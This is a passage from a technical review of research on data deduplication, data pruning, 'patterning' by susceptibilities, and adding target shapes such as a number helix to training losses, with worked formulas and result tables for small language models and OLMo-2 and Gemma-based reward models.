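Whether two documents count as duplicates may depend on the model that trains on them. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, compared the training gradients from 1,000 web documents with those from altered versions, including translations into Chinese, French and German. In weak models, a document and its translation often produced gradients no more alike than those of two unrelated English documents. In stronger models, the two gradients were consistently more alike, so training on the translation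 was closer to training on the original again.

They summarise this with a formula for how many independent examples a dataset is worth:

n_eff = n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K)

Here n is the number of documents and K is the number of distinct meanings. The value ρ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how similar the gradients are for two documents with the same meaning. Ten million documents that express one million meanings are worth about five million independent examples for a weak model with ρ = 0.1, but only about one million for a strong model with ρ = 0.9.

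Larger datasets contain more near-duplicates than smaller samples suggest. Kazdan and colleagues embedded 192 million educational web documents and found that the similarity between nearest neighbours rose steadily with sample size up to about ten million documents, then much faster. In a corpus of synthetic text, the faster rise began at about a tenth of that size.

When models with 34 to 344 million parameters were trained on limited pools of documents, repetition hardly affected the small models but increasingly raised the loss of the larger ones. The experiment used exact repeats because the models were too small to recognise semantic duplicates. The results give a good reason to remove semantic duplicates, but the experiment didn't test whether removing them by embedding distance produces a better model.

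*ManufactuBERT* (2025) used SemDeDup to prepare text for a language model about manufacturing, and also ran a small test of more aggressive pruning. Adding D4 gave no further improvement on a benchmark for recognising technical terms, and neither did removing duplicate passages instead of whole documents. Both comparisons covered only the first 12,500 training steps.

### Comparisons with other scores

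A geometric score combines a choice of what to measure distances between, such as embeddings or gradients, with a choice of which examples to keep. *Disentangling the Roles of Representation and Selection in Data Pruning* (2025) treats these choices separately. Researchers disagree about which examples to keep. *Clustering-Based Balanced Sampling and Allocation with Data Parallelism for High-Performance Fine-Tuning* (2026) keeps those farthest from the centre of each cluster of gradients, while *RS-Prune* (2025), which selects satellite images for training image generators, keeps those nearest the centre. Each rule could be right for its own task, but we can't tell which to use from the arrangement of the data.

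On labelled images and shapes, geometric scores compare fairly well with scores based on a classifier's errors or confidence. Besides the ImageNet results, *Exploring 3D Dataset Pruning* (2026) found that selecting 3D shapes by their embeddings consistently worked better than selecting them by a classifier's scores when all classes shared a single quota. One reason is that a classifier's scores aren't comparable between classes, so the ranking favours some classes over others.

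Such comparisons can leave out some of the work a method requires. *Dataset Pruning from First Principles* (2026) presents a method that needs no labels, but for two of its four datasets the embeddings come from a network trained for ten epochs on the full labelled training set. This follows a standard benchmark, but a developer who had to train such a network first would save less.

None of these experiments compares geometric pruning with a quality classifier or a loss-based filter for pretraining a large language model on web text. Good results on ImageNet don't show which would work better there, because ImageNet is already carefully curated, while web text contains a lot of material that is unusual only because it is bad. A rule that keeps hard examples, meaning those far from every cluster centre, might keep an advert full of garbled text that a quality classifier could recognise as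 junk.

### Patterning

*Patterning* is closer to control because it starts with a desired change in the trained model and works back to the training data. Wang and Murfet (2026) present this as the reverse of interpretability. The geometry here is that of the loss landscape, which describes how the loss changes as the weights change, rather than that of activations or embeddings.

They consider a probability distribution over the model's weights, called the posterior, which gives more probability to weights with a lower loss. An observable is any quantity that depends on the weights. For an attention head, for example, it can be how much the loss rises when only that head's weights vary. The average values of the observables under the posterior form a vector μ. The vector h describes how much weight each kind of training data receives. For small changes,

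dμ = χ dh

where dh is the change in the data weights and dμ is the resulting change in the observables. The matrix χ contains the susceptibilities, a quantity that *Structural Inference* (2025) had earlier used to study small language models. Each entry gives the response of one observable to extra weight on one kind of data. To find the data weights for a desired change, we invert the relation:

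dh = χ⁺ dμ_target

The pseudo-inverse χ⁺ gives the smallest change in the data that produces the desired result, if any change can. Suppose there is one observable and three training examples, with susceptibilities 2, −1 and −1. To raise the observable by 0.6, χ⁺ changes the examples' weights by 0.2, −0.1 and −0.1. The observable then rises by 2 × 0.2 + (−1) × (−0.1) + (−1) × (−0.1) = 0.6, and the total weight stays the same.

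The researchers estimate susceptibilities without retraining the model. They add noise to gradient descent so that the weights move around near their trained values, and record the observable and the loss on each example along the way. If the observable tends to be high when the loss on an example is low, giving that example more weight in training should raise the observable.

### Strengthening and suppressing a circuit

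Wang and Murfet first applied this to a two-layer language model with about three million parameters. They targeted the induction circuit, a group of attention heads that continue a repeated sequence. If "the cat" appeared earlier in a text, the circuit makes "cat" more likely after the next "the".

The susceptibilities of the model's 16 heads varied along a direction that distinguished tokens in repeated sequences from other tokens. Wang and Murfet multiplied the training weight of the tokens most strongly associated with the induction circuit by 0, 1, 2 or 4, and trained four models at each setting. The circuit almost entirely failed to form when the multiplier was 0, and formed earlier when it was 2 or 4. Models with normal weights usually had one induction head, while those with a multiplier of 4 often had three.

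The intervention worked in the predicted direction, but it had side effects. All the reweighted models had a higher loss on the original data than the normal ones, and suppressing the circuit also changed how the models responded to numbers and parts of words. Computing the susceptibilities took about 500 times as much compute as training the model. Repeated word pairs are easy to find with a text search, and the paper doesn't test whether reweighting those would have worked equally well.

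In two further experiments, Wang and Murfet edited the data by hand after looking at a map of the susceptibilities. Replacing long runs of spaces with single spaces removed a fin-shaped group of tokens from the map, and adding long runs of closing curly brackets created a similar one. These experiments show that editing the data changes the map, but Wang and Murfet didn't use the equation to choose the edits.

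### Choosing between solutions with equal loss

A stronger test is whether patterning can determine which of two solutions a model learns when both fit the training data perfectly. Wang and Murfet trained small transformers to recognise correctly nested brackets, such as (()()). The training data left out sequences such as ))((, which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are not nested. A model could therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or just by counting.

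The theory distinguishes such solutions by their local learning coefficient, λ, which measures how quickly the region of good weights shrinks as we demand a lower loss. If vol(ε) is the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum, then

λ = −log₂ [vol(ε/2) / vol(ε)]

as ε approaches zero. For a single weight with loss w², the region has a width proportional to √ε. Halving ε divides the width by √2, so λ = 1/2. For the flatter loss w⁴, the width is proportional to the fourth root of ε and λ = 1/4. A lower λ means that more of the nearby weights work almost equally well.

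If two solutions have the same loss, the posterior gives more probability to the one with the lower λ. Ignoring smaller terms, the odds are n raised to the power of the difference in λ, where n is the number of training examples. With 1,000 examples and a difference of 1, the odds are 1,000 to 1. To apply this to ordinary training, we also have to assume that gradient descent tends to find the solutions the posterior favours, which Wang and Murfet acknowledge is a hypothesis.

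The researchers measured the susceptibility of λ to 1,024 training sequences in models that had learned each solution. The sequences that should most raise λ for nesting relative to counting were nested except for two extra closing brackets, as in (()))). Those that should most raise λ for counting relative to nesting had nearly equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and often closed brackets before opening them. The researchers then added many sequences of each kind to separate copies of the training data and trained 100 new models on each version.

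They then tested the models on the unnested sequences missing from the training data. A model that checks nesting rejects these sequences, while a model that counts accepts them. Average accuracy was 31% with the original data. It fell to 0.4% with the almost-nested sequences, and all 100 models had learned to count. It rose to 50% with the almost-equal sequences, so more models had learned to check nesting.

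Both shifts were in the intended direction, even though the two solutions classify every added sequence identically. The measurements only partly supported the explanation. As predicted, the almost-nested sequences raised λ for nesting and left it nearly unchanged for counting. But the almost-equal sequences, which should have raised λ for counting, lowered it for both solutions, and more for nesting. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for an equation that describes small changes.

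Someone who knew both rules might also have thought of these examples without any measurements. An almost-nested sequence shows no error until the end, where the count fails, so counting is a useful cue. An almost-equal sequence often breaks the nesting rule early and only narrowly fails the count. Patterning would be more valuable where nobody knows what the competing solutions are, but the method used here required measurements on trained models of both kinds.

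### Reweighting a reward model

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) extended patterning from tiny models to a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B. Reward models score responses during preference training, and many favour long or heavily formatted responses even when the content is worse.

The benchmark RM-Bench measures this. In its Easy comparisons the correct response is longer or more formatted than the wrong one, in Normal comparisons the styles match, and in Hard comparisons the wrong response has the more elaborate style. The researchers used the losses on these three groups as observables and aimed for a higher loss on Easy and a lower one on Hard. The equation then gave a weight for each of 74,508 preference pairs. About 5% of the weights were negative, and the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected responses in those pairs.

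RewardBench 2 is a separate benchmark. All figures in the table are percentages of correct choices, averaged over five training runs.

| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 77.4 |
| Patterning, 3 observables | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 76.0 |
| The same, with short refusals restored | 76.7 | 70.7 | 57.0 | 76.0 |
| Patterning, 15 observables | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 73.1 |

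The method reduced the bias towards elaborate responses, but it also lowered accuracy from 96% to 52% on Easy comparisons about harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. Wang and colleagues traced much of this drop to 2,112 training pairs whose weight patterning had greatly reduced. In these pairs, a long, helpful answer was preferred to a short refusal. Restoring their normal weight brought accuracy back to 83% without weakening the reduction in bias. Using 15 observables, three for each of five kinds of question, nearly eliminated the drop but lowered the RewardBench 2 score more.

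Length alone doesn't explain the benefit. In a single run, weights based only on the difference in length raised Hard accuracy to 72% but cut Easy accuracy to 46% and lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 9.4 points. Patterning lowered that score by 1.5 points in the same comparison. The researchers tried the length-only method at just one strength, so a weaker version might have done better.

The test is also less independent than it should be. The researchers used RM-Bench both to set the target and as the main measure of success, and they consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings. The observables are ordinary benchmark losses, so this version of patterning targets behaviour rather than a particular internal structure. Wang and colleagues note that it is closely related to influence functions, which estimate how individual training examples affect a model's predictions.

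Computing the susceptibilities for patterning took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 GPUs, and the model then had to be retrained. SteerRM, which suppresses formatting features from an SAE while the reward model runs, needs no training. Its largest reported gain on Hard is 13.2 points, compared with 14.2 for patterning, though on a different model. But the patterning weights could be reused, which raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points in the 2B version of Gemma 2 and 13.6 in the 27B version, though by only 2.8 in Llama 3.1 8B. Another reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B, trained on a new set of 40 million preference pairs, scored 93.5% on Hard, so collecting better data can still achieve far more than reweighting existing data.

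## Adding a target shape to the training loss

Patterning tries to change a model's internal structure by choosing its training data. A more direct approach is to specify a shape in the loss, so that training pulls a concept's representations towards it. *Manifold Pretraining Engineering* (Hong, Ma and Zhao, 2026) did this with several shapes, mainly the helix that earlier research had found in models' representations of numbers. If models use a helix to add, a model that is given one early should learn addition sooner. The paper added a term for the shape to the ordinary loss, whereas some other experiments train on the geometry alone.

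### Measuring how well two shapes match

The extra term has to measure how far the model's arrangement of the items is from the target. Hong and colleagues use linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the relations among the items. We can't compare coordinates directly, because an activation may have thousands of entries and the target only eight, and the right shape could appear in any orientation.

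Let each row of a matrix H be the model's activation for one item, such as a number, and let the same row of F be that item's point on the target shape. We subtract the average row from each matrix and take the dot product of every pair of rows. This gives two tables of similarities, K = HHᵀ for the model and K′ = FFᵀ for the target. Then

CKA = ⟨K, K′⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖K′‖)

Here ⟨K, K′⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two tables, and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of K's squared entries. CKA is therefore the cosine of the angle between the tables. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains that CKA runs from 0 to 1 and doesn't change if we rotate either set of points or scale it uniformly.

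Suppose the concept is the four seasons, and the target puts spring, summer, autumn and winter at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Each season has a dot product of 1 with itself, −1 with the opposite season and 0 with its two neighbours. If the model has the same arrangement, but rotated and twice as large, its dot products are 4, −4 and 0 in the same places. The products of matching entries in the two matrices of dot products add up to 32. The matrices' norms, √128 and √8, also multiply to 32, so CKA, which is the ratio of these two numbers, is 1.

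If we swap summer and autumn in the target, spring is opposite summer and autumn is opposite winter. The target's −1s now fall where the model has 0s, so only each season's dot product with itself contributes to the sum. The sum drops to 16 and CKA to 0.5, even though the target has the same four points. With 100 points on a circle, a random permutation gives a CKA of about 0.02 on average.

The full training loss is

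L = L_task + λ(1 − CKA)

where λ sets the strength and 1 − CKA is an average over the chosen layers. In the example, the extra term is zero for the correct target and 0.5λ for the permuted one.

*Training the Untrainable* (Subramaniam, Mayo and colleagues, 2024) had already used 1 − CKA as a loss, with another network's activations as the target. This kept a simple type of image classifier from immediately overfitting, although its accuracy remained low. Some of the benefits appeared even when the guiding network was untrained. Hong and colleagues replace the guiding network with a shape they can write down.

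Their first attempt fitted a linear map from the activations to the target and penalised the remaining error, instead of using CKA. This had almost no effect on accuracy. A linear map can take 90 numbers in a 4,096-dimensional space onto any target, even a shuffled one, so the penalty didn't really constrain the shape. Braun's classifiers separated his examples almost perfectly for the same reason.

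### The helix and its shuffled control

For numbers below 100, the target has these coordinates:

F(x) = [cos(2πx/T) and sin(2πx/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100; x/100]

The sine for T = 2 is always zero, so the researchers drop it, leaving eight coordinates. The number 47 sits at 252 degrees on the period-10 circle, 144 degrees on the period-5 circle and about 169 degrees on the period-100 circle. 57 has the same position as 47 on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, but is 36 degrees further around the period-100 circle. For numbers up to 999, the researchers add a circle with period 1,000 and replace x/100 with x/1,000.

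An extra loss can affect training for reasons unrelated to the target shape, for example by changing the size of the weights. To check for this, Hong and colleagues also train with a shuffled helix, which has the same points but assigns them to the wrong numbers, so 47 might get the coordinates of 812.

*Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (Howe, 2026) uses a similar control. In grokking, a network memorises its training examples and only much later starts to solve new ones. Howe trained a small transformer on addition modulo 97, where 60 + 50 gives 13, and added a loss that pulled together the representations of certain problems. When the loss grouped problems with the same answer, 22 of 30 runs learned to solve new problems in the time allowed, compared with none of 20 when it used random groups of the same sizes.

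However, all ten runs without any extra loss also learned the task, so the experiment is stronger evidence that a wrong structure can block learning than that the right one helps. A follow-up, *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?* (Howe, 2026), paired each problem only with its reverse, such as 3 + 5 with 5 + 3, a grouping that doesn't use the answers. This worked in all 15 runs and was typically 2.7 times as fast as ordinary training. But holding the overall size of the weights at a well-chosen value, with no structural loss, could be just as fast as the best method that used a structural loss.

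A shuffled target also can't show what a neutral extra loss would do, because it pushes items towards the wrong places. Hong and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their control. In *How to Tame Grokking*, Kazanskii (2026) added a loss that had no information about where any item belongs and only penalised activations for spreading over too many dimensions. On modular addition, this cut the time to generalise from about 362,000 training steps to about 7,000.

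### Addition in small language models

Hong and colleagues pretrained language models on educational web text. In the main setting, each sequence of about 500 tokens ended with one addition problem using numbers up to 999, so arithmetic made up 2% of the data. They applied the shape loss to the numbers in these problems, from 5% to 40% of the way through training. No test problem appeared in training, even with its two numbers swapped.

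The researchers tried several learning rates with and without the helix and compared the best result from each. This matters a lot because at a learning rate of 0.001, the smallest model without the helix scored only 9.4%, about half its best result.

The table shows accuracy averaged over tests throughout training, so a model that learns early scores higher than one that reaches the same level late. Each figure is a mean over eight runs.

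| Parameters | Arithmetic share | Training tokens | Without helix | With helix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 million | 2% | 300 million | 18.4% | 69.9% |
| 190 million | 2% | 300 million | 29.1% | 78.5% |
| 505 million | 2% | 300 million | 24.4% | 77.4% |
| 53 million | 2% | 1.2 billion | 68.7% | 85.1% |
| 53 million | 7% | 300 million | 66.1% | 88.9% |
| 1.07 billion | 7% | 300 million | 53.3% | 89.4% |
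| 1.07 billion | 7% | 703 million | 79.3% | 92.3% |

The improvement is large, and it appears in all eight paired runs in every row. At 505 million parameters, all the models with the helix reached 90% accuracy within 300 million tokens, and none of those without it did.

With four times as many tokens, the 53-million-parameter model also reached 90% accuracy without the helix. With the helix, its first test above 90% came 2.1 times sooner, but the point after which accuracy stayed above that level came only 1.1 to 1.2 times sooner. So the helix mostly made learning faster, and with less data, this speedup determined whether the model learned the task before the data ran out.

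Hong and colleagues report that the gain grows with model size when the amount of data is fixed, because larger models without the helix did worse while those with it stayed at about 89 to 90%. When larger models also got more data, the gain showed no consistent trend. The longest runs used about 23 tokens per parameter, compared with hundreds or thousands for current language models, so we can't tell whether models trained on that much data would still benefit.

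The helix improved accuracy only when the numbers were in their correct positions on it. In the main setting at 53 million parameters, the correct helix raised average accuracy by 62.0 points over an ordinary model with the same learning rate, while the shuffled helix lowered it by 1.8 points. With 7% arithmetic, the correct helix raised accuracy by 32.4 points and the shuffled helix lowered it by 23.6.

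The main side effect was slightly worse prediction of ordinary text. After 300 million tokens, the models with the helix had 0.6 to 0.9% more bits per byte, a standard measure of prediction error. After 1.2 billion tokens, the difference was too small to detect.

### Splitting numbers into digits

The tokenizer in these experiments gives every number up to 999 its own token. The tokens for 47 and 57 don't show that both numbers end in 7, so the model has to learn this from the data. The helix supplies this information, but so does a tokenizer that splits 47 into 4 and 7.

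Hong and colleagues compared a shape loss with digit tokens for numbers from 10 to 99, using training text that was 7% arithmetic. Without a shape loss, the model typically reached 90% accuracy after 205 million tokens of text if each number was a single token, and after 31 million if each digit was. Adding a shape loss for a limited part of training reduced the whole-number figure to between 37 and 41 million. With both digit tokens and a shape loss, the model needed 20 to 33 million, so the shape loss added little to the benefit of digit tokens.

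The helix has no clear advantage over a much simpler method for learning addition. It might still be useful for a model already pretrained with whole-number tokens, since changing the tokenizer would be difficult.

The target also doesn't have to be the exact shape that interpretability research discovered. A target with a separate circle for each digit gave an average accuracy of 84.9%, compared with 88.2% for the helix and 38.2% with no shape loss. Someone who knew only how decimal notation works could have designed that target. For numbers from 10 to 99, the shape that the trained OLMo-2-7B model uses for numbers and a simple code for tens and units each gave 75 to 85% of the helix's gain.

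### Fine-tuning a model that is still learning

The developers of OLMo-2-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, published copies saved at many points during its pretraining. Hong and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune these copies on two-digit addition, which let them introduce the helix at different stages of the model's development.

The helix had its largest effect on a copy pretrained on only nine billion tokens. Fine-tuned on 7,000 problems, this copy reached 50% accuracy on new problems after 900 steps with the helix and 4,150 without it. After ten passes through the data, its accuracy was 99.9% with the helix, 61.9% without it, and still below 50% with the shuffled helix. Ordinary fine-tuning reached about 95% after 30 passes, but it took roughly five times as long as the helix to reach 90%.

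There are only 8,100 such problems, so the training set covered most of them, and many test problems had probably appeared in training in the opposite order. This overlap can't explain the difference between the two methods, because both used the same data. In a separate experiment with a later copy, the helix still raised accuracy by 11.3 points on problems that had not appeared in either order.

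A harder test used numbers up to 999, where the 7,000 training problems cover 0.7% of the possibilities. Without the helix, the model memorised every training problem and solved 0.8% of new ones. The helix raised this by 28.6 points, but almost all of the gain came from sums of 1,000 or more, where the last digit is a separate token. On smaller sums, the model with the helix reached 6.3%. It had learned a rule for the last digit, but it predicted the higher digits about as accurately as if it had copied the answer to the most similar training problem.

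The benefit depended on how well the model learned the task without the target. Across seven kinds of problem, the helix or a comparable target added 11.7 points on average when ordinary fine-tuning reached 50 to 75% accuracy, and subtracted 1.3 points when it reached more than 90%. The harm can be larger on related skills. In a copy of the model trained on 630 billion tokens, fine-tuning on two-digit sums with the helix lowered accuracy on three-digit sums from 68.1% to 57.7%. The shuffled helix lowered it to 54.6%, so most of this damage seems to come from imposing any new arrangement on a skill the model already has.

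Switching off the shape loss whenever training accuracy is above 50% avoids much of the harm. A copy that is still learning keeps almost the full gain (11.1 points instead of 11.2), and a more mature copy loses 0.5 points instead of 3.9.

### When to start and stop

The shape loss can also start too early. In pretraining on data that was 7% arithmetic, the researchers applied it to numbers in the web text and stopped it 40% of the way through. Models that started it 5% or 10% of the way through reached 90% accuracy after 86 million tokens, compared with 126 million for those that started at the first step. Starting at the first step also harmed language modelling about eight times as much. But the loss ended at the same point in all these runs, so models that started it earlier also had it for longer, and either the timing or the duration could be responsible.

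Hong and colleagues suggest that the shape loss does little until the model has formed some representation of numbers. In OLMo-2-7B, the geometry of numbers and months reached half its final strength by 21 billion tokens. The model could count forward through numbers only after 84 billion tokens, and through months only after at least 630 billion, so a shape loss could act after the geometry starts to form and before the model can count.

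Other experiments also show that a helpful extra loss can become a hindrance, but their results differ on when to start using it. *REPA Works Until It Doesn't* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trained image generators to match the internal features of a separate vision model. The gradients of this loss and the main loss pointed in similar directions at first, but opposed each other after about 400,000 steps. Switching off the extra loss at that point gave better images than keeping it, but switching it off after 100,000 steps gave worse ones.

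When Howe applied the structural loss only in the first 4% of training, all ten runs learned the task, compared with eight of ten when the loss stayed on. But Kazanskii found that a very early start was slower and less reliable than waiting until after 2,000 steps. In a similar toy task, Hong and colleagues found that an early start worked well with a target made of several circles, but a single circle applied from the first step stopped most runs from generalising. The best starting time therefore seems to depend on the task and the target, and developers would have to find it by trial and error.

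### Matching the shape to the computation

Adding a fixed number rotates every point on the helix by the same angle, but multiplying by a fixed number rotates different points by different angles. On the circle with period 10, multiplying by 3 takes 1 to 3, a turn of 72 degrees, and takes 2 to 6, a turn of 144 degrees.

Hong and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-2-7B on addition, subtraction and multiplication together, with one helix for all three. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with training on the same problems without the helix.

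| Tokens seen before fine-tuning | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 billion | +13.0 | +18.9 | −11.8 |
| 84 billion | +12.3 | +20.5 | −11.2 |
| 210 billion | −3.5 | −1.5 | −8.8 |

The geometry correctly predicts the results in the first two rows, and the last row shows that the helix stops helping once the model can already add. In a separate experiment, applying the helix only to the second number in addition and subtraction problems increased the gains on those operations and reduced the harm to multiplication to 1.0–1.5 points.

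The same reasoning suggests a logarithmic target for multiplication, since log(ab) = log a + log b makes multiplication a shift on a logarithmic scale. But neither this target nor several others, including one based on prime factors, helped on multiplication problems in the training format. At the usual strength, they all reduced accuracy, by 6.5 to 20.3 points. On questions in another format, the targets with prime factors raised accuracy by up to 8.5 points. Evidently, a model won't necessarily learn to use a shape just because it would make a computation easy.

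Hong and colleagues tested which properties of the helix matter. One target repeated every ten numbers, but its groups of numbers with different last digits overlapped, as in Fu and colleagues' LSTM. In the OLMo-2-7B copy that had seen 42 billion tokens, this target lowered accuracy by 5.4 points, while the full helix raised it by 10.8. A loss that only encouraged these groups to be separable, without specifying a shape, raised accuracy by 4.1 points. Fu and colleagues had only measured separability in trained models, so this experiment adds a causal test of whether it matters.

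The ideal helix also worked better than a real model's geometry. The researchers gave the same copy another target, the arrangement of numbers in the finished OLMo-2-7B. The copy matched it almost perfectly but scored 17.6%, compared with 18.0% without any target and 28.3% with the helix. In this case, training the copy toward the geometry the model would eventually develop did not help it add.

### Which tokens to shape

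In pretraining, the helix worked about equally well when applied to the numbers inside the addition problems (88.9% average accuracy) and to the same numbers in separate short prompts (88.2%). Applying a helix for the sum to the token where the model predicts the answer reduced average accuracy from 63.9% to 31.9% in runs with smaller numbers. The inputs need the right shape, and the model can apparently learn the rest of the computation itself.

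This makes the method easier to use, because a developer doesn't need to know where the model does the addition or even find the addition problems. When Hong and colleagues applied the helix only to numbers in ordinary web text, average accuracy rose by 43.5 points at 190 million parameters. The developer still has to identify the relevant tokens, which is much easier for numbers than for a trait such as honesty.

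The rule about location has an exception. When a model was fine-tuned on weekdays and months, a loss that pushed its representations into a circle at the token that predicts the answer did help, as long as the problems used for that loss kept changing. When the loss used a fixed set of 96 problems, the model memorised them and its accuracy on new problems fell by more than 30 points.

### Six targets at once

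Hong and colleagues also trained models with six targets at once: the helix, a sphere for cities, a sphere for countries, and three structures whose items were made-up words. The first of these three, "dimensions", is a three-dimensional lattice of combinations of physical units. The second is a torus that represents pairs of numbers that wrap round after 6, and the third is a grid that represents pairs of numbers from −2 to 2.

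All the targets except the helix encode the answers. The city questions ask which of two cities is closer to a third, and the sphere gives their positions. In the three artificial structures, the target gives the coordinates of each made-up word, which determine every answer. Good results on these concepts therefore show that a model can use structure it is given, but not that a general shape helps it discover new facts.

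The table gives average accuracy during training for the 53-million-parameter model. For each concept, the model without targets uses the best of six learning rates. The last column compares final accuracy, after the shape losses had been off for the last 60% of training.

| Concept | Without targets | With six targets | Difference at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 23.6% | 70.5% | +33.9 |
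| Dimensions | 47.3% | 81.2% | +30.7 |
| Cities | 86.3% | 92.6% | +3.7 |
| Countries | 89.3% | 95.1% | +3.7 |
| Torus | 63.0% | 85.0% | −3.0 |
| Grid | 41.0% | 60.6% | −1.6 |

The targets didn't noticeably interfere with one another, and with them the model matched the final accuracy of the best model without them after only 8 to 30% of the training. At 1.07 billion parameters, average accuracy still rose by 49.9 points on numbers and 45.0 on dimensions, and language modelling was no worse on average.

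Training on all six targets also raised accuracy on dimensions by 13.5 points over training on the dimensions target alone. Shuffling the torus and grid targets eliminated the improvement, so it came from their similar structure. The improvement is hard to rely on because it appeared at 190 million parameters but not at 505 million.

The two negative figures in the last column show that some of the gains didn't last. Accuracy on the torus peaked at about 98% while its target was active and then fell to 90%. Keeping all six losses on until the end fixed this, and the model finished ahead on every concept. This fix was tried after the earlier results were known. The result also differs from the one for the helix alone, where applying the loss for a limited period worked better than applying it from start to finish.

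The dimensions target shows more clearly that the effect of a shape loss may not last. When trained with this target alone for four times as long, the model ended with only 29.5% accuracy on the hardest new questions, though it remained almost perfect on questions from its training data. Its representations also drifted away from the lattice. The results for numbers held up much better, and most of their gain in the table came after the shape loss had stopped.

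### Supplying a number's value

The difference between the helix and the other five targets isn't completely sharp, because a number's position on the helix also determines its value, and those values determine the sums. To test how much this matters, Hong and colleagues left 15 numbers out of the fine-tuning problems. Accuracy on problems containing those numbers rose by 13.1 points when the shape loss included them and by 8.4 points when it didn't, so most of the gain didn't depend on specifying their positions.

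A target can supply information directly. In another experiment, researchers kept 54 three-digit numbers out of every addition problem in pretraining, so the model saw them only in web text. Without the helix, models correctly added the held-out numbers from 700 to 999 at most about 11% of the time. When the helix loss acted on the embeddings, the vectors the model starts from for each token, accuracy reached 99%.

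They then gave these numbers the positions of other numbers. In seven of eight runs, the model answered 94 to 99% of the problems as if each number were the one whose position it had received. This gave the researchers precise control over what each token meant to the model. But in runs where the shape loss stopped partway through, further training overwrote the positions within about 2,000 steps and accuracy fell. The addition problems in training never used these numbers, so the ordinary loss did little to keep their positions in place.

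### Beyond numbers

To test how widely the method applies, Hong and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-2-7B on tasks from 36 domains, including planets, musical keys, animals and military ranks. Their target shapes were circles for cycles, lines for ordered lists, spheres for places and trees for classifications. The representations moved close to the target in all 216 runs, so if a run showed no benefit, it wasn't because the loss failed to change the shape.

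Among targets that didn't encode the answers, only those for numbers and months robustly improved accuracy, by 41.6 and 21.6 points at their better checkpoints. Targets for letters and number words lowered it. The test was uninformative for many other domains because the model scored close to zero or almost perfectly without any target. The shapes were also rough guesses, and better ones might have helped.

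The result for months is somewhat surprising, because Feucht and colleagues' work on Llama-3.1-8B suggested that reshaping the circle would not affect the computation. Llama and OLMo-2 may work differently, or a tidier circle may make it easier to tell which month the question is about, however the model then computes the answer.

Imposing the helix after training had no such benefit. Hong and colleagues gave addition problems to OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters and moved the activation for each number to its ideal point on the helix. Accuracy never rose by more than two percentage points, and the more capable models got worse. But moving a number's activation to the ideal point for a different number reduced one model's accuracy from 49% to 2%, while an equally large shift in a random direction had no effect. The models therefore use this part of their activations to add,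 but making the shape more regular helps only if the later layers can still learn to use it.

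## Training on internal geometry alone, and fixing a concept's location in advance

Hong and colleagues added a target shape to the ordinary training loss, so their models also learned from the right answers. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, researchers dropped the ordinary loss and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B using only a loss on the activations in one layer, then tested whether the model's answers had improved.

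### Month arithmetic

The questions have the form "What month is four months after June?" Each has an input month (June, or 6), an offset (4) and a sum (10). The 1,074 questions have sums up to 96, and fine-tuning used only the 210 with sums up to 24. The original model was always right when the sum was 12 or less, but it answered only 36.3% of all the questions correctly.

Earlier work had found that Llama adds month numbers using circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. To train these circles, the researchers first need a readout, a fixed formula that turns an activation h into a position on a plane:

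φ(h) = Ah + b

The rows of A are two linear probes, one for the cosine and one for the sine, that the researchers had trained on plain addition. They used eight readouts at the last token in layer 18. These measure the input month and the offset, each at periods 2, 5, 10 and 20, but not the sum.

The ideal position of a value v on the circle with period T is

u(v) = (cos(2πv/T), sin(2πv/T))

On the period-5 circle, each unit is a turn of 72 degrees. The number 3 is at 216 degrees, and 8 is at 576 degrees, which is a full turn plus 216. Both have the target (−0.81, −0.59) because they have the same remainder when divided by 5. They are on opposite sides of the period-10 circle, which distinguishes them. Before training, the researchers rotate each ideal circle to fit the model's existing arrangement as closely as possible and enlarge the circle by 45%.

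The loss has one term for the centres and one for the spread:

L = average of ‖m(v) − t(v)‖² / r² + λ(σ/σ₀ − τ)²

Here m(v) is the average position of the questions with value v, t(v) is the target for that average, and r measures how far apart the averages were in the original model. The spread, meaning the typical distance of questions from their average, is σ now and was σ₀ in the original model. The desired ratio σ/σ₀ is τ, set to 1.25. If r is 2 and one average is at (3, 1) with its target at (3, 3), that value contributes 2²/2² = 1 to the average in the first term. If the spread has grown from 2 to 3, the ratio is 1.5 and the second term is λ × (1.5 − 1.25)² = λ × 0.0625.

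The spread term matters most in a version of the method that pulls each question to the target individually. In that version, removing the term made questions with the same value collapse towards a single point and lowered accuracy from 69.6% to 45.0%. When the loss pulled only the averages, removing the term lowered accuracy by about two points.

The trained part was a small LoRA in layer 4, and nothing after layer 18 was trained. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the best version of each method.

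| Model | All sums | 2–24 (used in training) | 25–48 | 49–96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.3 | 79.0 | 22.9 | 27.4 |
| Ordinary LoRA | 71.9 | 100 | 78.0 | 58.6 |
| Geometric training | 73.3 | 96.8 | 66.9 | 67.9 |

The overall difference is too small to matter. Both methods scored 62.8% when the researchers chose the settings by accuracy on sums from 25 to 36. But geometric training seems to carry over better to large sums. It did better on sums above 36 in 73 of 85 pairs of runs with the same layer and LoRA size. An ordinary LoRA trained on all the questions answered every one correctly, so this advantage would help only where training answers are missing.

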